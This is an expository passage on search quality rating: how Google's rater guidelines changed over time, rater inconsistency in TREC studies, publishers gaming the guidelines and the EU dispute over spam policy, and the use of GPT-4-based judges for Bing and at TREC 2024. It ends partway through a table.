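Google's manual was 22 pages long in 2003. By 2013 it had grown to 161 pages, and Google published a 43-page abridgement, according to Rijo. Google dated the first full public edition 12 November 2015 and released it a week later.

Google has revised the text often since. Search Engine Roundtable's list of updates, Search Engine Land's *Change log* and Google's change logs together show at least twelve editions between July 2018 and September 2025, or about one every eight months. The September 2025 edition was still current when Rijo described it in October 2026, so by then Google had gone longer without a revision than at any time since July 2018.

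| Edition | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2013 or 2014 (accounts differ) | Expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness (E-A-T) enter the guidelines |
| November 2015 | Google rewrites the text for searches on phones |
| July 2018 | E-A-T becomes the basis of much of the wording on page quality |
| July 2022 | New definition of YMYL; wording that suits all devices |
| December 2022 | "Experience" turns E-A-T into E-E-A-T, with trust at the centre |
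| November 2023 | Simpler definitions for the Needs Met scale |
| March 2024 | Significant factual errors become a sign of an untrustworthy page |
| January 2025 | First definition of generative AI; new rules on spam |
| September 2025 | Broader definition of YMYL for government and society |

The definition of YMYL, which determines how strict a standard a page has to meet, shows how much revisions can change a single criterion. Google's change log covers only the previous two years, so comparing older definitions takes some searching. A copy of the May 2019 edition of the guidelines appears in a statement that the lyrics company Genius submitted to a US House subcommittee.

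In that edition, Google applied the YMYL label to pages that could "potentially impact the future happiness, health, financial stability, or safety of users". It listed all online shops regardless of what they sold, pages for other transactions, pages with financial, medical or legal information, and pages with news and official information that citizens need.

By December 2022, Google defined YMYL by topic instead of by type of page. A topic counted if it had "a high risk of harm" because content about it could "significantly impact the health, financial stability, or safety of people". Google had removed happiness from the definition, along with the general entries for shopping and legal information. It had set a higher threshold by replacing "potentially" with "significantly", but had also widened the definition to include harm to people who never see the page and to the "welfare or well-being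 of society". It now placed topics on a spectrum and gave a table of examples, in which buying prescription drugs is clearly YMYL and buying pencils is not.

Google kept this wording in March 2024. A comparison by Search Engine Roundtable shows that until September 2025, the category for society covered groups of people and "issues of public interest, trust in public institutions, etc". Google then renamed the category "YMYL Government, Civics & Society" and added elections and voting by name, along with "any other informational topics about government, civics or society" if they affect people's lives.

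| Page | May 2019 | December 2022 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop selling prescription drugs | YMYL | Clear YMYL | Clear YMYL |
| Shop selling pencils | YMYL | Not YMYL | Not YMYL |
| Guide to how a city council passes its budget | YMYL | Debatable | Probably YMYL |

A pencil shop that changed nothing after 2019 therefore moved out of the strictest group. It still had to be trustworthy, but raters no longer had reason to hold it to a pharmacy's standard. The budget guide fell under a named category (information about government processes) in 2019, lost it, and more or less regained it in 2025. Google doesn't use the budget guide as an example, so that row is an interpretation of Google's wording, and two raters could well disagree about it.

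### Shifts in raters' habits

Ratings can drift while the manual stays the same, as Bing's sudden shift in April 2021 showed. To measure how consistent one person's standard is, researchers need that person to rate the same thing twice, preferably without noticing. TREC's assessors had done this by accident, because the web collections contained mirrored sites and the news collections contained stories that agencies had sent out more than once. For *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (2011), Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson searched eight years of TREC judgments for pairs of near-identical documents on the same topic. They counted only pairs in which the assessor had called at least one document relevant. The last two columns give the average number of documents between the two copies.

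| Collection | Pairs | Inconsistent | Gap, consistent pairs | Gap, inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-1 to TREC-3 | 809 | 15% | 64 | 79 |
| TREC-6 | 273 | 16% | 32 | 133 |
| TREC-7 and TREC-8 | 379 | 19% | 61 | 83 |
| WT10g (web pages) | 1,706 | 17% | 207 | 457 |
| GOV2 (web pages) | 12,484 | 19% | 131 | 213 |

These rates would be lower if they included pairs that the assessor rejected both times, but they are still high for people judging nearly the same text on the same topic. When Scholer and colleagues checked samples by hand, only about 3 percent of the matches were not duplicates, so false matches explain little of the inconsistency. With three grades instead of two, the rate for GOV2 rose to 24 percent. On the worst topics, assessors contradicted themselves on up to 79 percent of the pairs.

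Assessors were less consistent when more documents came between two copies of a document, a statistically significant difference for TREC-6 and both web collections. They may have forgotten their criteria, or their idea of relevance may have shifted as they worked. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but they affect scores differently. Forgetful assessors err in both directions, so many of their errors cancel out. An assessor whose standard is tightening tends to give lower scores later. Seeing similar documents in between made assessors more consistent, perhaps because it reminded them of their earlier standard.

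Scholer and colleagues also found that assessors' judgments tended to carry over from one document to the next. In GOV2, assessors judged 20 percent of all documents relevant, but 42 percent of those that came right after a relevant one. This could have happened because relevant documents were next to each other in the list, so the researchers also checked the duplicates, where a difference in content could not explain a change in judgment. The chance that an assessor would accept the second copy after rejecting the first was 3 percent overall, and 8 percent when the document just before the second copy was relevant.

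If standards shift during the work, early and late judgments might also rank search systems differently. Scholer and colleagues split each topic's relevant documents into an early half and a late half and ranked the systems on each. For GOV2, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.61. Random splits gave 0.76 to 0.95, so having half as much data doesn't fully explain the low value. For TREC-8, tau was 0.40, and only three systems made the top ten on both halves.

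This test is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because assessors judged documents in order of identification number, which grouped the news collections by source. The early half might be mostly Associated Press stories and the late half mostly *Los Angeles Times* articles, and some systems may have been better at finding articles from one source than the other.

Longer instructions didn't help much. The first 100 TREC topics had descriptions averaging 60 words, two or three times as long as later ones, and assessors still contradicted themselves on 13 percent of the pairs. The University of Waterloo team that judged TREC-6 documents while searching for them contradicted itself on 8 percent, compared with 16 percent for NIST's assessors. The team probably saw similar documents close together, because its search software returned them in ranked lists. The comparison is small, though,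 and the two groups judged different sets of documents.

A TREC assessor judges a topic for a single evaluation, so the study shows that a person's standard can be unstable over a few hundred documents, but not how far a workforce's standard moves over several years. Turnover is an additional source of drift in search rating programs. New raters learn from the current trainers and audits, and may interpret the same sentence in the guidelines more strictly or loosely than the raters they replaced.

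### Changes in the web and its users

Google warns raters that its examples were accurate when it added them but that websites may have changed since, so it mostly uses snapshots of pages. Some of the examples are old. The September 2025 edition still illustrates duplicate results with two addresses for the singer Jason Castro's Myspace page. This example's age does no harm, because raters can still learn to recognise duplicates from it.

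Outdated advice can mislead raters. In May 2019, Google told raters that some pages would require RealPlayer or Adobe Flash, and that these were "generally safe to download". Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020. After that, a page that asked visitors to install Flash deserved suspicion, so a rater who followed the old advice could have trusted a malicious page. Google had removed the advice by December 2022.

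The signs raters use to judge a criterion can also become unreliable, even when the criterion's meaning stays the same. Google asks raters to consider how much effort went into a page's main content. A long, fluent article used to be some evidence that a person had spent hours on it, but a language model can now produce one in seconds. Raters who still treat length and polish as signs of effort will overrate such pages. In January 2025, Google added a definition of generative AI to its rater guidelines, along with rules against mass-produced pages.

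Needs Met ratings are especially likely to become outdated as users change, because they depend on what people mean by a query. The guidelines cover this in a section called "Query Meanings Can Change Over Time". The meaning of "nice pictures" changed within hours of the attack in Nice, so a rating from the week before would have favored the wrong results, but most changes are slower and harder to notice.

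### Why Google keeps revising

Leaving a rubric unchanged would not keep ratings comparable, as the Flash advice shows, because raters would be applying the same words to a web that had changed. They would also have to work around whatever the rubric left out.

In an overview of how it maintains the guidelines, Google says some revisions address problems it has found in search results. In 2017, for example, it added more detailed examples of hoaxes, misleading pages and unexpectedly offensive results. Other revisions help with concepts that raters find difficult, such as a 2020 explanation of how to tell whether a dictionary or encyclopedia entry would be useful for a query. The October 2021 edition mostly made the language clearer and reorganised the text. Google says it tests all changes to make sure they have the intended effect, but the overview gives no results.

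Google usually describes its updates as small. It said the November 2023 edition involved no "major or foundational shifts" and called the September 2025 edition a "minor update" with "small clarifications", according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. This is partly fair, because Google already gave "who can vote" as an example of a YMYL topic in 2022, so adding elections to the definition mostly made an existing rule explicit. The phrase about any other government topic is harder to see as only a clarification.

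Clarifying a rule can change the average score even if the rule itself stays the same. If raters have been misreading the rule, a clearer sentence can correct them and so change their ratings. In the change log for January 2025, Google lists "updated rating ranges" as a minor change, next to fixed typos. If these are the ranges of acceptable ratings for its examples, updating them affects the ratings raters learn to give.

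The amount of new text is a poor guide to its effect. Search Engine Roundtable (2020) used software to count 281 replacements and 233 insertions in the October 2020 edition, but in such a count a corrected typo counts the same as the change from "potentially" to "significantly".

### Comparing scores across editions

As an invented example, suppose a company converts Page Quality ratings to points, from 0 for Lowest to 100 for Highest, and has raters score the same 1,000 pages under two editions of its rubric. The new edition adds a rule that a health page can be rated no higher than Low if its author shows no medical knowledge. The rule affects 120 pages, 80 previously rated Medium and 40 rated High.

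| Rating | Points | Pages, old edition | Pages, new edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Low | 25 | 160 | 280 |
| Medium | 50 | 390 | 310 |
| High | 75 | 300 | 260 |
| Highest | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average score | | 56 | 52 |

The score falls from 56 to 52 although the search engine returns the same pages. Suppose engineers improve the software over the following year, and the improved version scores 54 under the new edition. This looks like a loss of 2 points from last year's published score, but it is a gain of 2 points over the old version's score under the new edition. The company can detect the gain only if raters rescore some of last year's results under the new edition.

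Skipping this step in later years and adding 4 points to every new score would be risky. If 200 of the 1,000 pages are about health, the average for health pages fell by 20 points and the average for the others didn't change. A query set with twice as many health pages would need a correction of about 8 points. A new rule can also reverse the order of two systems if one returns more of the pages that the rule penalises. The company may have intended that reversal when it wrote the rule.

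Reusing stored ratings, as Google does, becomes riskier after a stricter edition of the guidelines comes out. Old results keep their generous ratings while new ones are rated strictly, so a proposed change looks worse than it is unless the company rates the old results again. Google's yearly targets for the score have a similar weakness, because a new rule could make a team miss its target.

A company can rate just a random sample of pages twice. In the example, the rule's effect on a single page has a standard deviation of about 12 points, since most ratings don't change and a few fall by 25 or 50. A sample of 400 pages would measure the 4-point shift with a typical error of about 0.6 points, assuming that raters always give the same page the same rating under the same rule. If two such ratings typically differ by 20 points, the error doubles to about 1.2, and the company needs four times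 as many pages to bring it back to 0.6.

Repeated ratings can also show where a change in the score came from, as long as the company varies only one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What raters score |
|---|---|
| A new edition | The same saved pages at the same time, with half of the raters using each edition |
| Changed habits | The same saved pages at two different dates, under the same edition |
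| A changed web | Saved and current versions of the pages, at the same time and under the same edition |

Scholer and colleagues suggest a simple version of the test for habits, which is to slip duplicates into the assessors' ordinary work. A search company could do this for years with the same few hundred saved pages, though raters might eventually recognise them.

Saving a page doesn't preserve everything a rating depends on. Raters research a site's reputation on the live web, so someone who rates a page from 2019 today will find today's reviews. They also may not know what people meant by a query six years ago. Comparing two editions of the guidelines is difficult too, because raters who have learned the new rule can't easily forget it, and experienced ones may keep applying the old rule out of habit. The company may need a separate group of raters for each edition, and should assign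 people to the groups at random. Otherwise it could mistake a difference between the groups for an effect of the new text.

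## How publishers respond to the guidelines

Publishers want their pages to rank higher, and many hire consultants in search engine optimisation (SEO) to help. Google keeps its ranking formula secret, so the SEO industry reads each edition of the rating guidelines for hints about it, as Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)* explains. The guidelines describe good pages partly by visible features, such as a named author, and publishers can add some of these without improving the page.

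### How the rubric became public

In March 2008, the SEO writer Aaron Wall found an internal Google guide to recognising spam and shared it with his readers (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google's Internal Search Quality Rating Guidelines Leaked*, 2008). CBS News' *Google's Leaked Guide Unveils Clues* passed on to online merchants one leaked edition's list of what raters looked for: shopping carts, return policies, shipping calculators and gift registries. A 125-page edition leaked in October 2011 after an anonymous reader sent it to Search Engine Roundtable (*Google's Quality Rating Guidelines Leaked, Again*, 2011).

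Google released a version of its own in 2013. It described the guidelines as "rating specifications" and the 43-page document as a "Cliff's Notes" version of them. Search Engine Land's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release* compared it with the 161-page internal edition and listed 34 changes. Google had cut about 50 pages on page quality and rating examples, which anyone creating web content would have wanted to read. It had also cut instructions for catching spam, such as selecting all the text on a page to reveal hidden words, or clicking a "Make a Purchase" button to see whether it led to a different company's shop. The public version still described these kinds of spam, so Google was more willing to tell publishers what it disliked than how raters found it.

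Google published the full guidelines in November 2015, a month after another leak. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Publishes The Full Version Of The Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015) reports that Jennifer Slegg, who had a copy of the leaked October edition, confirmed that the 160-page public version was complete. Google said it had first published guidelines to be transparent about how it works and to help site owners understand what it looks for. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Search Quality Raters Guidelines Not A Guide For Search Rankings* (2026) gives another reason, which could also be true, that the guidelines kept leaking until Google gave up.

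Google has since given site owners advice that can sound contradictory. In an October 2018 post, it called the guidelines "a good starting point" for advice on great content (quoted in Strategic Revenue's *Human Quality Ratings and Guidelines Continue to Become Center of Debate*). A month later, John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, said they were "not one-to-one" with the ranking algorithm (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Quality Raters Guidelines Are Not One-To-One With The Ranking Algorithm* (2018)). In May 2026, Mueller reminded site owners that the guidelines are "insightful to read through" but "not a guide for search ranking".

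The two pieces of advice are consistent if the guidelines describe the results Google wants rather than how its software finds them. Google engineer Paul Haahr described them this way in a 2016 talk, according to detailed notes by the SEO consultant Rae Hoffman (Sugarrae's *A Call for a Search Discussion*). Haahr said that when people wonder why Google is doing something, it is most often trying to make its results look more like the guidelines. The guidelines may therefore be a poor guide to what ranks well today but a better one to what Google will try to reward next.

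### From the rubric to the rankings

Publishers never see the ratings, and no single rating changes a page's ranking. They can benefit from the guidelines only indirectly, through the ranking software that Google tunes using the ratings.

Raters have to consider the author's expertise, for example. If they give higher ratings to pages by experts, engineers will favour changes that move such pages up, and models trained on the ratings will learn to do the same. But the software can only infer expertise from features of the page, the site or the wider web that tend to go with it. If one of these features is a detailed author profile, a publisher can add a profile and rank higher without knowing any more about the subject. Adding a profile won't help if the software ignores profiles, even though it might impress a rater.

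Publishers don't know which features Google's ranking software uses. They can change a page and watch its position, but the position may also move because Google changed its software or competitors changed their pages. Many therefore work through the whole rubric. Cyrus Shepard, an SEO consultant who has worked part-time as a rater, turned it into a scorecard for clients. *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard* lists 15 steps, from identifying the searcher's intent to researching the site's reputation. Confidentiality agreements prevented Shepard from using Google's own forms. A scorecard like this can reveal faults, but site owners who fill it in are judging their own work, and a better score isn't evidence that the page will rank higher.

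When many publishers copy a feature, it also becomes a worse sign of quality. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 pages are good, and that at first only 200 pages have a detailed author profile. After reading the guidelines, the publishers of 200 more good pages and 400 more poor ones add profiles. These numbers are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with a profile | 200 | 800 |
| Share of them that are good | 80% | 45% |
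| Pages without a profile | 800 | 200 |
| Share of them that are good | 30% | 20% |

A profile was strong evidence of quality at first, but most pages with one are now poor. A model trained on the earlier pages would overrate 440 poor pages instead of 40. Google can retrain the model on newer ratings, but raters may also have learned to trust profiles. Some honest publishers had good profiles from the start, but their profiles now count for less because other publishers copied them.

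### Improvement, imitation and deception

Publishers can respond to the same guideline in very different ways. A health site that learns that Google wants medical expertise could pay a doctor to correct its articles, which would help readers even if the site's rankings never changed. It could instead pay the doctor for a photograph and the words "medically reviewed" after a glance at each page, or it could invent a doctor. A rater who looks only at the page may not be able to tell which of these the site did.

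The press rarely covers real improvement, so most of the evidence for it comes from consultants describing their own work. In a comment on Hoffman's notes, the consultant Alan Bleiweiss said he cleared away advertisements, widgets and other distractions from the main content to help clients whose sites had lost rankings. These changes are much like those the guidelines call for, and they would benefit readers. But Bleiweiss gave no figures, and consultants have an interest in describing such work as successful.

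Content farms, sites that publish large numbers of cheap articles on whatever people search for, are a better documented case of pages that met the standard without being good. Haahr said that from 2009 to 2011 Google received many complaints about low-quality content while its raters' scores were going up. A shallow article can be highly relevant to a query, so the raters may have been scoring correctly. Their scores didn't capture quality, which Google also cared about. Google then defined page quality as a separate measure, which is why raters now use two scales.

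Inventing an expert is deception. In November 2023, the technology site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of writers who didn't seem to exist. The portrait of one of them, "Drew Ortiz", was for sale on a site offering AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said that an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the articles and assured it that people wrote them, some under pen names. The case shows that a profile on a famous site can be false and that the site's own publisher may not have checked it, though it doesn't establish that anyone created the profiles to please Google.

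Google now lists made-up author profiles and false claims to be a medical professional as examples of deception that should get the Lowest rating. This rule is hard to apply because a rater who searches for an invented author will probably find nothing, which is also what they would find for many real people who write for small sites. Since raters aren't supposed to mark small sites down for this, a publisher may be less likely to be caught if it gives an invented author modest credentials than if it presents the author as famous.

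### The spam rules of January 2025

In January 2025, Google expanded the guidelines from 170 pages to 181 and rewrote the sections on Lowest and Low ratings to match its spam policies more closely, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025). All the practices in this table get the Lowest rating, and its wording and examples come from the September 2025 edition.

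| Practice | What the publisher does | Google's example | What a rater can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain abuse | Buys a lapsed web address that people used to trust | Casino content on a former elementary school's site | Old copies of the site in the Internet Archive |
| Site reputation abuse | Places pages on someone else's trusted site | Sponsored payday loan reviews on an educational site | Whether the site's readers would expect such a page |
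| Scaled content abuse | Makes many pages with little effort or originality | Automatically reworded text from other sites | Several other pages on the site |

Expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse exploit a weakness in reputation research. A good reputation is evidence about the people who earned it. If a charity lets its web address lapse and a seller of medical products buys it, old praise for the charity is not evidence about the products.

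The rule on scaled content applies however the pages were made, so raters should give Lowest if they strongly suspect the practice, even if they can't tell whether a person or an AI model wrote the text. Google also gives Lowest to a single page if all or almost all of its main content is copied, reworded or AI-generated with little effort, originality or value to visitors, even if the page credits its source. But using AI does not by itself lower a rating, and rewording can be valuable, as when an expert explains a government policy in plain language.

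Judging pages by their value makes more sense than trying to detect AI, since publishers could easily hide which tools they used. But to judge a page's value, raters have to know what other pages already offer. Google suggests that raters check for copied text by searching for one of the page's sentences in quotation marks. This finds exact copies but fails when a language model has rewritten every sentence.

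Site reputation abuse is the hardest of these to identify, because it depends on the publisher's motive. Google allows a site to host other people's content, and considers it abuse only if the site publishes it mainly to exploit its own standing in the rankings. Coupons on a news site are abuse if an outside service supplies them and the main reason they are there is the site's reputation. Coupons that come directly from merchants are acceptable, as are advertising articles that a publication promotes to its own readers. Two coupon pages could look the same to a rater but deserve different ratings, and the contract that would distinguish them is private.

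### The dispute with European publishers

A "manual action", in which a human reviewer at Google penalises a particular site, matters more to a publisher than a Lowest rating. Google introduced its penalties for site reputation abuse in March 2024 and widened the policy that November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). News publishers objected because many earn money from sponsored sections, vouchers and product reviews with sales links.

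Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* defends the company's policy with the example of a disreputable payday lender that pays a respected site to publish its content, so that both users and Google's systems think they are dealing with the respected site. Google says smaller publishers support the policy because such pages would otherwise outrank theirs. News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) replies on behalf of the newspaper industry and is modelled almost sentence by sentence on Google's post. In its version, a struggling newspaper hosts a partner's content to pay for its reporting, and Google calls this legitimate business spam. Both descriptions probably fit some sites. News Media Europe says the policy harms thousands of publishers across Europe but doesn't explain the figure, and Google doesn't say how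 many sites sell their reputation.

In *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025), Richard Reeves of the Association of Online Publishers describes a publisher that dropped its outside coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the policy and did all the work itself. Google penalised it anyway, and its voucher traffic never recovered. Reeves also complained that Google counts freelancers as third parties without saying how much freelance work is too much. The publisher is anonymous and Google's reasons are unknown, so the penalty may have been wrong, or Google may have correctly decided that the vouchers still relied on the newspaper's name. Either way, the publisher couldn't tell from the rule what would satisfy Google.

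Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) states that moving penalised content to another part of the same site doesn't resolve the problem, and that Google may treat the move as an attempt to evade the policy. A publisher that hides the content from search must still contact Google and explain what it has done before the penalty can be lifted. These conditions make superficial compliance harder, but they also delay publishers who are correcting honest mistakes.

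On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google, according to *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim* (Berry, 2025). The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large technology companies, requires Google to rank business users on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A lawyer for the complainants alleged that Google had launched its own coupon services straight after penalising its rivals. Google called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

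The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which is probably more than the policy was worth to Google. On 28 August, Google announced in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from 30 August these penalties would no longer affect results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For those searches, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks independently. The penalties continue elsewhere, so a page can rank much lower for someone searching from Boston than for someone in Berlin. The Commission welcomed what it called the "repeal" of the policy and said it would monitor the new one, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026).

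Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares Google's new approach, separating a section from its host site, to withdrawing a subsidy. A penalty pushes a page below where it would otherwise rank, while separation removes the advantage it got from its host. A newspaper's coupon page could rank about the same either way. Separation seems to suit the problem better, because if the page gains nothing from the newspaper's reputation, Google has less need to decide why the newspaper published it. But Google has only said that it "may" separate a section, and has not said how long this takes.

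Owners of small sites have a different complaint. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a meeting at which Google acknowledged to independent publishers that its algorithm had unintentionally destroyed good sites. Google offered them no compensation or quick recovery, while large publishers got an EU investigation on their behalf. The account is openly critical of both Google and the large publishers, but it suggests that software meant to demote imitations of good pages can also demote the originals.

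### Have the results become worse?

In 2024, Janek Bevendorff and colleagues published *Is Google Getting Worse?*, one of the few systematic studies of this question. They monitored Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year, using 7,392 queries for product reviews. Most of the reviews in the search results contained affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission on sales, though only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. Large spam campaigns also succeeded on all three search engines. Google's updates reduced the spam, but often only temporarily.

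The study shows that search engines had a serious problem with pages written to rank and sell. It doesn't show that search as a whole got worse, because product reviews attract far more of these pages than most subjects do, and simple text isn't always low quality. The study also ended before Google's 2024 spam policies took effect. In April 2024, Google reported that its latest changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 percent. Google did not publish the measurement behind this estimate of its own success, which needs outside confirmation.

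Neither finding isolates the effect of the public guidelines. Publishers would write for the rankings even without seeing the guidelines, and Bing had the same trouble as Google. The rise of content farms is more informative, because they flourished before Google officially published any of its guidelines, when people could already learn what Google rewarded by looking at its results.

### Google's guidance on AI search

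Google also gives site owners advice that it writes specifically for them. Mueller said in August 2026 that if a change calls for action by site owners, Google publishes the details, "usually well in advance", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Announces Search Updates For Transparency, Actionable Updates Get Blog Posts* reports. (Publishers got two days' notice of the new European policy.)

By October 2026, Google had revised its advice on helpful content to put more emphasis on a page's "main content", a term from the rating guidelines. In *Google Changed Its Helpful Content Guidelines To Emphasize Good 'Main Content'*, Haynes (2026) took the revision as a sign that a significant core update, a broad change to Google's ranking systems, was coming. Google did launch a core update in November, but it launches several in most years, so the timing is weak evidence that the revision signaled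 it. The prediction does show how closely consultants read small changes in Google's wording.

On 30 November, Montti (2026) reported in *Google's New Documentation Shows How AI Search Ranks Web Pages* that Google had new guidance on how its AI search features select and rank pages, and on how site owners can improve their chances of being cited. Google also has separate guides to optimising a site for AI search and to using AI-written content. The rating guidelines show publishers how a person should judge a page, while a guide to AI search covers how software chooses pages. Mueller said the rating guidelines are not a guide to ranking, and a guide to AI search is closer to being one.

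The marketing industry has quickly adopted the new target. Search Engine Journal, which published Montti's article, is promoting an "AI visibility scorecard" to replace site traffic reports. News publishers have a more basic worry, because a reader who gets the answer from Google's AI summary may never visit the page it draws on. Search Engine Land's *Google vs. publishers* reports that the European Commission is investigating Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews in a separate antitrust case. A publisher could follow all of Google's advice, get cited, and still lose visitors. If that becomes common, publishers will have less reason to spend money on better pages, even if Google clearly describes what makes a page better.

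### Should the rubric be secret?

Google tried to keep the guidelines secret, but thousands of people who worked for outside companies had the text, and it leaked repeatedly. While it was officially secret, only publishers with good contacts or an SEO consultant could get a copy. When Google published the guidelines, a small charity got the same text as a large marketing agency, though the agency still has more time to study it.

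Publication also lets outsiders dispute the standard. Genius, for example, could give Congress a complete edition of the guidelines (Genius Media Group, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2019), and European publishers could object to Google's spam policy covering freelancers because Google had written it down. Outsiders may also notice mistakes in the instructions. Haahr described how raters kept giving good scores to results with a map for the query "texas farm fertilizer", a brand that people buy in local shops, though few of them would want to visit the company's headquarters. Google discovered the problem itself and added examples telling raters that a map is a bad result if the user is unlikely to go there, but someone in the fertiliser trade would have known this without an experiment.

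Publishing the guidelines tells dishonest publishers what to fake, but the risk varies by instruction. It is low where making good pages is the easiest way to comply, or where raters check independent sources. It is higher for anything a publisher can simply type onto the page. Instructions for catching cheats are the riskiest to publish, because honest publishers hardly need them. Google left some out in 2013, but now explains in public how raters look for copied text. It also tells raters to check the Internet Archive for signs of an expired domain, which is safer to reveal because a new owner can't easily rewrite the archive's old copies.

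Nobody has compared a secret rubric with a public one under otherwise similar conditions. Still, publishing the criteria looks like the better choice for Google, because the text would probably leak anyway and secrecy did little to stop the content farms. The case for secrecy is much stronger for individual ratings, gold labels and the exact features the ranking software uses, because a publisher who had them could test whether a trick works before using it.

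## Language models in place of search raters

Since late 2022, Microsoft has used language models, together with expert human raters, for most of the Bing quality measures that depend on ratings. Researchers call a model in this role a language-model judge. It costs far less than a crowd of raters and doesn't get tired. But one model now supplies judgments that used to come from many people, so its tendencies affect every query.

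### Bing's method

Microsoft used to improve its ratings indirectly. It studied what searchers wanted, wrote the findings into guidelines and trained raters to follow them. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe a more direct method, in which searchers' own verdicts determine which judge Microsoft uses:

1. **Collect gold labels.** Employees, contractors and members of the public mark results as good, neutral or bad during their own searches. Each record includes the query, a description of what the person wanted, and at least two results.
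2. **Choose a model and a prompt.** The prompt is the written instruction that the model receives with each result. Engineers keep the combination that most often scores the result the searcher preferred above the other one. They had about 2.5 million such pairs, from about fifty countries.
3. **Label at scale.** The chosen model rates results for as many queries as the engineers need.
4. **Keep auditing.** Every week, trained assessors re-rate a sample of the model's recent labels, and specialists investigate any change in the pattern of disagreement. The model also re-rates a fixed set of queries, whose labels should stay the same from day to day.

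Unlike auditors' gold labels, these come from the people who typed the queries.

Microsoft compared the model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, with three groups of people. "Typical crowd" means its general pool of raters, who get minimal training:

| Who rates | Accuracy | Time to get labels | Labels per unit of time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | +24% | Hours to days | 1/100 | 8 |
| Best crowd raters | +19% | Hours to days | 1/15 | 5 |
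| Typical crowd | baseline | Hours | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | Minutes to hours | 10 | 1/20 |

By these figures, one label from an employee costs as much as 160 from the model. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because Microsoft doesn't give the baseline. If typical raters matched the searcher on 60 pairs out of 100, employees would match on about 74 and the model on about 77, so the model's lead over employees is small. The comparison may also make the model look better than it is, since Microsoft chose the prompt whose labels best matched searchers' labels and reports results only for that prompt.

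Microsoft also retrained parts of Bing's ranking software on the model's labels and changed nothing else. Thomas and colleagues report that this improved relevance as much as about six months of ordinary work. They don't say whose labels they used to measure the improvement. If the labels came from the same model, some of the gain could be the ranking software learning to match that model's judgments.

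The published experiments cover relevance, which is closer to Google's Needs Met rating than to its Page Quality rating. They don't test whether a model can research a site's reputation or identify its owner. Microsoft still has separate systems for spam and misinformation, and people help decide how Bing treats health and finance.

### How much the prompt matters

The prompts in the published experiments are at most a few hundred words long, far shorter than Google's manual for raters. To find out which parts of a prompt help, Thomas and colleagues wrote 32 versions by including or leaving out five features. They had GPT-4 judge 3,000 query-document pairs from an old TREC collection and compared its judgments with the original assessors'. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 depending on the prompt. Two groups of trained human assessors had reached 0.52 on other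 TREC documents.

| Addition to the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Score topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score | +0.21 |
| A narrative explaining which documents count | +0.06 |
| A short description of what the query means | +0.01 |
| "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| Simulate five raters and average their scores | −0.13 |

The researchers included the job title in the prompt partly to evoke Google's guidelines, and were surprised that it made the labels worse. When the model simulates five raters, it writes all the scores in one answer, so each score can influence the next and the simulation can't replace five hired raters. The most useful addition to the prompt used the terms "topic" and "trustworthiness" without defining them, and probably helped by making the model work in steps.

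Small changes in wording also had large effects. The researchers wrote 42 paraphrases of the instructions in the prompt that had a kappa of 0.64, without changing the task. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across the paraphrases. Nobody could have told which would do best by reading them, but the researchers could find out by testing. In 989 of 1,000 random splits of the data, the paraphrase that did best on one half also beat the original prompt on the other half.

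Prompt wording still matters with newer models. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan, the judge was OpenAI's much later GPT-5.6. Softening the rules in its prompt lowered its kappa with human experts from 0.54 to 0.46. A revised prompt is in effect a new edition of the rubric that applies to every label at once, whereas human raters would take time to learn it.

### The comparison at TREC 2024

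A test at TREC in 2024 let outsiders examine the method on new queries. It was part of a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents that a search engine finds. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) evaluated 77 sets of search results from 19 teams in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. Their judge was UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's method that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took the queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so the model was unlikely to have seen any judgments for them.

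UMBRELA judged all 301 queries by itself. NIST's assessors judged some of them in one of three ways: without any help, after UMBRELA had removed the passages it considered non-relevant, or after the same filtering and with UMBRELA's grades on display. The table compares system rankings based on each group's judgments with rankings based on UMBRELA's, using nDCG@20, which scores the top twenty results:

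| Assessors' procedure | Queries | Kendall's tau, all queries together | Kendall's tau, average for one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
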